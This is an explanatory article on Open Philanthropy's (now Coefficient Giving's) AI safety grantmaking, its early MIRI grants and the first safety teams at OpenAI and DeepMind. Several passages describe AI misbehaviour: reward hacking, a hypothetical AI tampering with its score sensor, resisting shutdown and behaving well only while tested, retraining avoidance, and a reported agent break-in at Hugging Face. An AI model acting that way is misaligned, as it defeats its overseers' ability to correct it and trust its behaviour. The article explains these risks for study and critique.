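# Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding and the growth of safety teams at frontier AI labs

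## Who pays for AI safety research and who does it

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. In 2015 only a handful of people did it for a living. By 2026 it was a profession, with teams at the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) and researchers at universities, dozens of nonprofits and several governments. The labs paid for their own teams, and much of the money from outside the labs came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Whether these funders also decided what the researchers studied depends a good deal on how each one provides its money.

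### Safety, alignment and governance

Suppose a manufacturer builds a robot vacuum cleaner that learns from a score, and the score is the amount of dirt it picks up. Cleaning the floor raises the score. So does emptying the bin onto the carpet and picking up the same dirt again, all day long. A robot that learns the second method meets the goal its maker wrote down and leaves the house no cleaner. Researchers use the term reward hacking for this, and it happens outside imagined households. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, list it among the faults that current AI systems have shown, next to strategic behaviour to avoid retraining. (Alexander Berger is Coefficient Giving's chief executive and Emily Oehlsen its president.)

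Alignment is the attempt to get an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, even when those differ from the goals they wrote down. Technical AI safety includes alignment and also much work that assumes alignment may fail. This work includes tests for dangerous abilities, classifiers that catch harmful outputs, defences against users who try to use prompts to bypass a model's safeguards, and interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

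AI governance is research and advice on the laws, standards and institutions that should manage AI. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's AI programme page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, invited governance proposals in six areas, including law, international governance and the internal policies of frontier companies. Governance overlaps with technical work. For example, testing whether a model could help someone design a pathogen is a technical experiment, and the result may determine whether a company releases the model or a regulator intervenes. Funders also spend heavily on field-building, meaning fellowships, courses, centres and events that bring more people into technical or governance work.

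### Where the work happens

The investors and customers who fund the rest of a lab also pay for its safety team's salaries and computing. Those salaries are high. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that some people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company.

In university research, the university usually pays the professor, and outside grants pay for students and equipment. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces Open Philanthropy's grant records, lists a $775,000 grant in February 2025 to a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how AI agents can work with and around people (*UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*). OpenAI's nonprofit arm also gave Berkeley $950,000 in 2024 for "superalignment", OpenAI's word for controlling systems more capable than people, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor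 Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

Independent nonprofits rely mostly on donations, and some have grown large that way. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Berger, the CEO, whether such groups would exist without philanthropy, and Berger answered that Redwood clearly would not.

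Taxes fund the government institutes that the United States, the United Kingdom and other countries have set up. Berger told Smith that these institutes have struggled to keep staff. He has an interest in saying so, since his organisation funds the alternative, but the salaries the labs offer make it easy to believe.

Labs give outside researchers computing credits as well as cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits on the company's model-training service for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn beside Moskovitz as a private funder of research into whether advanced AI threatens humanity. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running table on the Effective Altruism Forum, put Coefficient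 Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at about $400 million, and those of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund at $35 million. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving provided roughly 70% of that year's philanthropic funding for AI safety.

### GiveWell, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and then the project management software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna left a job at the *Wall Street Journal* in 2011 to work out how to give the fortune away, and that year the couple started a foundation, Good Ventures. She drew on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good, though she told Forbes India that she prefers to stress the ideas over the label.

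GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 to evaluate charities, was already doing something close to what Tuna wanted. In 2011 GiveWell and Good Ventures started GiveWell Labs, a joint project to look beyond proven charities at any cause where a large donor might do unusual good. They renamed it Open Philanthropy in 2014, and in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), it became an independent organisation with its own staff, finances and governing body. The two organisations are still linked through their boards. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and sits on GiveWell's board, while Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's.

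Unlike a typical foundation, Open Philanthropy had no endowment of its own. Its staff investigated and recommended grants, and the money generally came from Good Ventures or from donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors advise on how they are spent. That is why its public grant notices say that it "recommended" a grant. Forbes India reported in late 2025 that Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, recommends almost all of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's grants. It also reported that Good Ventures held about $10 billion and that Moskovitz personally had about $11 billion more. Coefficient Giving's communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that the organisation had worked as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures for most of its history.

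Open Philanthropy announced its new name on 18 November 2025, in part to loosen its association with Good Ventures. Outsiders thought the two were the same, which was a problem now that Open Philanthropy also wanted money from other donors. It turned its programmes into funds that those donors could join. The other reason for the change was that "Open" had referred partly to an unusual degree of transparency, including publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, and the organisation had found that this did not scale.

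### How the foundation chooses

Coefficient Giving (2025) compares causes on three criteria before it commits money. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, on the reasoning that an extra dollar goes further where few others are giving. Tractability is how much philanthropic funding can contribute to progress.

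Lead poisoning is the clearest example of the method. It contributes to around a million deaths a year, and philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it before the foundation organised a joint fund. There was also evidence that the problem was tractable. After researchers found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the food safety authority acted, a follow-up study found blood lead levels roughly 30% lower.

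AI fits the foundation's criteria for choosing causes less neatly. Berger described the original reasoning to Smith as "a low probability, but a really big outcome", and in 2016 the foundation put the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution) at 10% or more within twenty years. The cause was clearly neglected, since few philanthropists were paying attention to it. The case for tractability was weaker. Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the governance grants, in which he could not say whether tighter regulation would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

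The definition of neglectedness counts only philanthropic resources, so a lab could hire hundreds of safety researchers without making the cause any less neglected on that measure. Coefficient Giving responds that competition pushes companies to underinvest in safety, because a company benefits from a more capable model at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on other people. That is a good reason to expect too little safety work overall, but a funder can't use it to identify which work the labs will pay for anyway, and a grant for that work would achieve very little.

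Once the foundation has picked a cause, it practices hits-based giving, which means looking for the grants with the highest expected value even when most of them will probably fail. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an announcement from another funder, explains that with this approach most grants return little or nothing and an occasional great success makes up for the rest.

A hypothetical $1 million grant with a 2% chance of doing $200 million worth of good has an expected value of $4 million (0.02 × $200 million). That is more than a certain $3 million worth of good, even though the grant will fail 49 times in 50. If a funder makes fifty such grants with independent chances, there is still about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that all of them fail. A long run of failures is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement, which makes it hard to hold a hits-based funder to account. Grants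 on AI risk are also not really independent, because nearly all of them would lose their value if the danger turned out to be much smaller than the foundation thought.

Berger's favourite example of a hit is MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The foundation made its first grant in 2019, giving $250,000 to what was then a side project of some Stanford students. The first cohort under the MATS name had five fellows. The programme now takes several cohorts of around 100 a year, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger chose this example in 2026, knowing it had succeeded, so it illustrates the method, but testing the method would require looking at the misses as well.

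Feedback is also poorer in AI safety than in the foundation's other work. For a global health grant, according to Forbes India, each dollar must do as much good as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving finds such calculations less informative when the goal is to make a catastrophe less likely, and relies instead on qualitative comparison and ranking. Staff opinions about which research looks promising therefore matter more.

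### Kinds of grant

The terms of a grant determine how much the funder's opinion influences the researchers. General support leaves the recipient free to spend the money as it chooses. Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts, a small group that studies strategic questions about advanced AI, $100,000 in general support over two years, according to a grant record reproduced by the Longterm Wiki. A project grant pays for a stated piece of work, so the recipient cannot simply decide to study something else. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Risk Management Frameworks (2024)* records a $713,000 project grant for developing risk management frameworks and analysing AI standards.

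In a request for proposals, a funder publicly describes the work it wants and invites applications. Arizona State University's bulletin *Funding Opportunity* (2026) relayed a Coefficient Giving call on AI and global health, with a budget of $10–30 million and a deadline in August 2026. The call explicitly excluded new AI health tools. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research named 21 research areas but offered many kinds of funding, from quick payments for access to AI models to seed money for new organisations. A call can therefore limit the subject while leaving grantees fairly free in how they work on it. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than open calls, according to the bulletin.

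In regranting, a funder gives money to an intermediary that picks the final recipients. The clearest example in AI safety is Manifund, a platform where individual regrantors make independent decisions and everything is public. In 2025 it made 234 grants totaling about $6 million, an average of about $26,000, while the bulletin's figures for Coefficient Giving imply an average of nearly $1.8 million. Coefficient Giving has used regranting on a large scale outside AI safety, including a $150 million competition for other foundations in 2022. Berger is unenthusiastic about regranting as a way to save effort, because the intermediary also needs grantmaking staff.

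### Why the totals disagree

Berger reported in his letter of 12 March 2026 that Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, totalling $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. It gave more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025. The bulletin's $400 million figure covers the same organisation and year.

Most of the gap probably comes from a difference in scope. Berger's figure covers only technical research, while the bulletin's compiler added up the public grants of two whole funds, which also pay for governance work and field-building. The grant counts are harder to reconcile. The compiler found 226 public grants. If more than 200 of those were technical, fewer than 26 grants would have to account for the remaining $243 million or so. It seems more likely that many grants never appear in the public lists, and the compiler says the total of non-public grants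 is unknown. Outside counts have become harder since the change of name, because each fund now shows its own selection of featured grants, whereas Open Philanthropy kept one central database.

Other totals are compiled by donor. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $50 million in 2025, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, but that sum includes work on nuclear weapons. Some lists leave out money that a broader definition of AI safety would include. For example, the grants in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* went to groups working on journalism, education and economic fairness, which few people in the field would classify as AI safety. The same dollars can also be counted twice when Coefficient Giving funds an organisation that then makes its own grants.

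The largest gap in the funding data is spending inside the labs. Labs mostly do not publish what they spend on safety salaries, and they disclose even less about the computing their safety teams use. Safety spending is also hard to separate from other spending, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. As a rough illustration, if each safety researcher cost $2 million a year, a figure chosen to fit Berger's "millions of dollars a year", a hundred of them would cost a lab $200 million annually before computing, which is more than Coefficient Giving's entire technical safety budget for 2025.

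## Why Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety, 2015 to 2017

In August 2015 Open Philanthropy published a short investigation of the risks from advanced AI. Few groups worked on these risks, and Open Philanthropy found budget figures for only two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, raised about $1.2 million in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a budget of about $1 million a year and also studied other threats to humanity.

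Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who ran Open Philanthropy, had known MIRI's arguments since 2007 and had long doubted them. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled assuming that any topic this important would have experts, and that their silence meant they had strong counterarguments. He guessed that the counterargument was that people would build advanced AI as a tool that answers questions rather than an agent that pursues goals.

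Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, met more people who worked on AI, and gathered that most of their colleagues had no particular reply to MIRI and were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. Then the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that a highly capable AI with badly chosen goals could end humanity. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher make the tool argument. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. This removed his main objection, but it also left Open Philanthropy with no obvious experts to ask which research deserved funding.

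### Musk's $10 million and the first grant round

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston, brought together AI researchers from universities and companies and experts in economics, law and ethics in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015. It kept journalists out and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The institute then issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it.

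Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million that month. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him agreeing with the leading researchers who called safety important. Karnofsky thought the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, but the letter and reports from the conference convinced him that researchers were not holding back a strong rebuttal.

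The institute invited proposals for the first $6 million and received about 300 applications asking for about $100 million, according to Future of Life Institute (2015). Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals, and a panel of experts made the final choice. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after concluding that the panel would otherwise have to reject good projects.

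Musk's donation had to be distributed in equal parts of $2 million a year for three years. If the panel gave $200,000 of it to a one-year project, $200,000 would have no project to fund in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's grant also helped with this problem by covering shorter projects, and Open Philanthropy's staff helped some applicants spread their budgets over a longer period.

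In July 2015, the institute announced 37 winners, who shared about $7 million. Their projects included work on learning people's preferences from their behaviour, on AI systems that explain their decisions, and on human control of autonomous weapons. The institutes at Oxford and Cambridge shared £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Many grants were far smaller. AI Impacts received $49,310, which Grace expected would help pay one part-time researcher (*New funding for AI Impacts*, 2015).

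Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had been choosing the winners. Its technical adviser on the panel was Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese technology company Baidu and later a co-founder of Anthropic. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Amodei argued for 11 proposals to reach the second stage. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that the ten would probably have been rejected at the first stage without him. If so, Amodei was responsible for the inclusion of about a tenth of the winning projects in the field's first formal grant competition.

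According to the update, an estimated eight of the 37 projects were also below the funding line until Open Philanthropy added its money. After a year, six of these seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That is a modestly good result, though the people judging the projects had helped run the round. They also thought eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway.

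The small grants may have limited what the round could achieve. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the stages, and Open Philanthropy suspected small budgets were part of the reason. It thought this might also explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks that was driving progress in AI.

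By 2017 Open Philanthropy was also more worried about researchers who described their existing work as safety research to get a grant. A funder that can't judge the research will have trouble telling such a proposal from a sincere one.

### Karnofsky's case for AI

Karnofsky announced in May 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. Open Philanthropy had few grants ready to make, so it mainly committed senior staff time, which he considered scarcer than money.

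Karnofsky's argument began with how soon transformative AI might arrive. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gave several tests for transformative AI. One was whether AI could do, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. With moderate confidence, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

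He had little hard evidence for these numbers. In the survey he considered most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to carry out most human professions by 2024. Karnofsky suspected the respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with Amodei and two other young researchers, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample.

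Open Philanthropy then argued, in a companion post by Karnofsky, that transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe. He described two main ways this could happen. One was misuse, in which a dictator or terrorist group uses AI to develop some enormously powerful technology. The other was an accident, in which the AI pursues a goal that its designers specified badly.

He illustrated accidents with DeepMind's Atari player, which learned to choose controller inputs that raised its game score. A far more capable system, acting outside a video game, might find that it could tamper with the sensor that reports its score and set the reading to the maximum. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or undoing the change. It might also behave well in every test, because it could not carry out this strategy until it knew enough about the world.

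Karnofsky's argument depended on the size of the potential harm, since he did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely overall. If, for illustration, transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and would then have a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the combined chance would be 0.5%, or one in 200. That would be enough to justify a philanthropist's attention if the harm could include the permanent loss of most of what people value and the estimates were roughly right, though for most policy problems the same chance would be a reason to work on something else.

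Karnofsky then argued that other funders were neglecting the problem. Musk was the only large private donor he knew of, and Musk was now focusing on OpenAI, then a new nonprofit lab. (Open Philanthropy itself would commit $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.) Government funders appeared to be heavily constrained. The few organisations that specialised in AI risk had little contact with mainstream machine learning researchers, who had little career incentive to work on the problem.

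The last step, that useful work was already possible, had long been the one he doubted most. He had worried that AI might change so much before it became dangerous that safety research done in 2016 would be irrelevant. He now gave that objection less weight, partly because it is weaker if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, the scenario he cared about most. His advisers had also shown him specific problems that researchers could start on, such as getting a system to notice when it faces a situation unlike its training. He later added a reference to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a June 2016 paper that described several of them.

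### Why researchers came before research

Karnofsky's main near-term goal was to increase the number of people thinking about how to reduce the risks, especially people with strong technical backgrounds, rather than to fund work on just one of these problems. Any particular line of research might lead nowhere, but the people who had worked on it would still have years of experience when more advanced systems arrived and the important problems became clearer. He also thought that philanthropy was well suited to supporting a field slowly over many years. Later in 2016, Open Philanthropy funded a new centre at Berkeley under Russell, which fitted this plan.

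This is a sensible way to spend money when nobody knows which research will matter, but it makes the spending hard to evaluate, because a project can fail completely and still count as having trained someone. Karnofsky partly anticipated this when he wrote that the field would grow best if the people he supported were doing good and plausibly useful work, which meant somebody still had to judge the work.

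### The consultation and the echo chamber

Before publishing, Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI and machine learning researchers outside its existing circle, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. Twenty-five agreed, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Most seemed generally supportive, and Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected.

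He became slightly more confident as a result, which was about as much as the conversations justified. A few prominent researchers whom he thought likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample was probably tilted in his favour. Most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the question. Their support usefully showed that mainstream researchers would not find the plan absurd, but it was poor evidence that the risk was real.

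Karnofsky worried, with good reason, that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community were reinforcing his views in what he called an "echo chamber". Daniel Dewey, his programme officer for AI risk, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on timelines for him, was MIRI's former executive director. Two technical advisers, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had received support from the 2015 grant round. Almost anyone who knew such a small field would have had similar ties, but Karnofsky still lacked an independent check on his circle of advisers.

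He also thought the grants could do harm. If Open Philanthropy promoted particular lines of research without real support from leading AI researchers, those researchers might take all work on AI risk less seriously. Publicity could bring exaggerated press coverage and premature regulation, which he believed would be unhelpful in 2016. He acknowledged that the well-funded labs might cover all the important problems themselves, making his grants unnecessary.

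### What MIRI studied

MIRI tested these concerns almost immediately. It had worked on AI risk for longer than nearly anyone, it wanted funding, and its research was unlike anyone else's. Founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, it spent its early years publicising the dangers of AI and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its main research agenda, Agent Foundations, aimed to work out mathematically how a highly reliable AI system should reason, before anyone built one.

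Much of this work concerned logical uncertainty. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth decimal digit of pi can reasonably say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this answer, because it gives every statement that follows from the axioms of mathematics a probability of 1 and every statement they rule out a probability of 0. A real machine must often act before it has finished calculating, so MIRI wanted rules for assigning probabilities in the meantime.

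Another problem was how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. An AI that designs its successor needs some way to trust the successor's reasoning. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the most direct guarantee is unavailable.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four were papers, and two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt) reviewed each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result was unpublished and confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

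First, the advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning. This was a serious objection for Open Philanthropy in particular, because it had made the cause such a high priority due to the possibility of transformative AI within 20 years.

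They were also disappointed by MIRI's progress. Reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper on computer-checked proofs did impress them. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence about MIRI's progress, but MIRI also had no practical way to demonstrate that progress to a donor. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others, but he had also collaborated with MIRI, so he was not fully independent.

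Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but said there was a case for any annual amount between zero and $1.5 million. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest in its history.

Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the quality of its papers. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. Supporting it would add researchers to the field and preserve an unusually pessimistic point of view. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's staff deserved some compensation for the great deal of time they had spent on the review. But it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic style had often put mainstream researchers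 off the whole subject, the kind of damage Karnofsky had warned about in May.

### What changed in 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years and said it now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The new grant came to $1.25 million a year, close to the amount Open Philanthropy had rejected fourteen months earlier.

The main reason was one very positive review of the result that had been confidential in 2016. MIRI had since published the result as "Logical Induction", which describes a method that, according to MIRI, assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. The prices count as reasonable if no betting strategy that a computer can run efficiently could make unlimited profits while risking only a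 limited loss.

Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as a machine learning researcher with an interest in safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. It had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work. Its advisers as a group remained sceptical, but Open Philanthropy had become more confident that MIRI's research had some real chance of proving extremely valuable. For a funder that looks for rare successes, such a chance can matter more than the average opinion. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of its whole approach.

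The review was new evidence, since no outside expert had assessed logical induction in 2016, but it mainly addressed the doubts about the quality of MIRI's mathematics. An elegant theory of logical uncertainty could still be of little use for making deep learning systems safe, and Open Philanthropy gave no new argument on that point.

Both grants were for general support, so MIRI could keep working on Agent Foundations despite the reviews. But Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it would be more likely to renew MIRI's funding after two years if there were a clearer case that Agent Foundations was relevant, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other positive impact. MIRI had announced the machine learning agenda in May 2016, before it received the first grant, so the grant cannot have prompted it. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500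 over two years, this time after an investigation by a committee, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

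## The first safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2016 to 2020

The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind worked with existing neural networks, mostly ones that learned to play video games or move simulated robots, whereas MIRI wanted a theory of how an ideal AI should reason before anyone built one. The labs paid the researchers' salaries, but Open Philanthropy had close ties to the work because the two best-known members of OpenAI's team, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, had also been advising the foundation.

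### DeepMind's founders and the ethics board

DeepMind's founders took AI risk seriously years before the company announced a safety team. Shane Legg, who started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said in 2011 that awareness of the possible risks was "too low", according to *Google DeepMind society too must ask more ethical questions* (2014).

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* put the price at about $500 million and reported that the sale depended on Google creating an ethics board. A later feature, *DeepMind and Google*, gives the price as $600 million and describes how Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give DeepMind access to Google's money and computing power while leaving it a separate entity.

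Outsiders learned almost nothing about the board. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google several times who sat on it and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer came at a press conference in January 2016, when Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board and that its discussions were confidential. The condition is good evidence that the founders cared about the issue when they had the most bargaining power, but outsiders could not tell whether the board ever changed a decision.

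The safety team was easier to follow because it published its research. In June 2017, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) described "a team dedicated to technical AI Safety" at DeepMind. Leike, Martic and Legg also co-wrote the three DeepMind papers from 2017 and 2018 described below, one of which was joint work with OpenAI. Jan Leike was the first-named author on two of them, and Legg, who worked on the team's research, was a founder of DeepMind.

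Without an official head count, author lists give a rough estimate of the team's size. Eight DeepMind researchers wrote the team's main 2017 paper, which suggests a core group of perhaps five to ten. Such lists can include people from other teams and omit members who worked on something else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) has 30 authors, including three of the eight from 2017 (Legg, Tom Everitt and Victoria Krakovna).

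The count also depends on what qualifies as safety research. Pushmeet Kohli, who led another research team at DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that making AI reliable is part of building it, just as keeping a bridge standing is part of designing one. If he is right, counting only the safety team misses much of the relevant work. But his definition would also let a company count a lot of ordinary engineering as safety work.

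### OpenAI's team

OpenAI started as a nonprofit lab in December 2015. Amodei joined OpenAI from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, in the summer of 2016 and led the safety team. OpenAI's *Team update* that August mentioned his work on speech recognition and his part in a new paper on AI accidents.

Christiano first came to OpenAI as an intern, when OpenAI's *Team update* described him as a PhD student at Berkeley. Tang, Clark and Brockman later announced in another update that he had joined full-time. Geoffrey Irving worked with Christiano and Dario Amodei on a 2018 proposal. The team had at least these three members, counting only the OpenAI researchers named on its best-known early papers.

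OpenAI gave its safety researchers considerable standing. Amodei was a vice president by December 2020, when OpenAI (2020) announced that he was leaving. Philanthropy probably had little to do with his arrival, because Open Philanthropy did not fund OpenAI until 2017. It did so because it wanted some influence at a leading lab.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which OpenAI mentioned when it introduced Amodei, did much to define the field. It described five ways a machine learning system could cause an accident, meaning harm that its designers did not intend. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, and one each at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

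Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were all among the authors, and the acknowledgements thank Holden Karnofsky and Daniel Dewey for discussions. These ties do not show that the funders chose the five problems. If anything, these researchers had been advising Karnofsky.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Two of these result from giving the robot the wrong objective. It may cause negative side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that lets it clean faster. It may also engage in reward hacking, for example by switching off its own vision so that it never sees a mess.

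Scalable oversight is a problem even when a designer knows the right objective, because checking whether the system meets it may take too much time or effort to do often. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and set aside lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object it finds.

The other two problems come from what the robot hasn't learned yet. Safe exploration means trying new methods without disastrous experiments, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions unlike those in training. For example, a robot that learned to use harsh chemicals on a factory floor could do a lot of damage in an office.

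Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point for every second it takes. The direct route takes three seconds and breaks a vase, for a score of 7. A detour around the vase takes five seconds and scores 5. Since the vase does not affect the score, the robot learns to break it.

The designer could subtract 5 points for a broken vase. The direct route would then score only 2, and the robot would learn to take the detour. But the room also contains lamps, sockets and walls, and no designer can list everything the robot should leave alone.

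Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment. One version compares the room with how it looked at the start. This would also penalise the robot when a person moves a chair, so the robot would have a reason to stop people from moving chairs.

A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot already holding a heavy box. The designer also has to decide how to measure the difference between two rooms, including whether a spinning fan counts as constantly changing or staying the same. None of these fixes fully works, but each failure leaves a narrower question researchers can study.

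"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appealed to machine learning researchers largely because they could work on its problems, such as how to keep a robot from knocking over a vase, without believing that AI might end humanity. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they didn't need to invoke extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They described MIRI's approach as more philosophical than theirs and less concerned with modern machine learning.

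"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also connected its five problems to existing research, particularly on safe exploration, and proposed experiments for each. One was to show an agent its reward in only a random 10% of its attempts at a task and measure whether it still learned nearly as quickly. A graduate student could run that experiment and publish it as ordinary machine learning, which helped with the lack of career incentives that Karnofsky had noticed. Amodei's reputation probably helped too, since he had been a lead author of Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system that came close to human accuracy on many tasks.

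Later authors treated the paper as a founding text. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a "landmark paper", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the cleaning robot to introduce the subject. The paper and the 2015 open letter both helped make researchers more receptive. The letter had already made it easier for them to take the subject seriously, and the paper gave them something specific to work on.

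The drawback of this framing is that a method that works for an office robot might fail on a system capable enough to deceive the people checking it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that the same basic problems would become more important as AI advanced. That was a reasonable guess, but nobody could test it in 2016.

### Learning from human comparisons

One of the paper's suggestions for scalable oversight was to train a model to predict the reward, so that people would need to judge only a small part of an agent's behavior. OpenAI and DeepMind together applied this idea to modern reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) reported the results.

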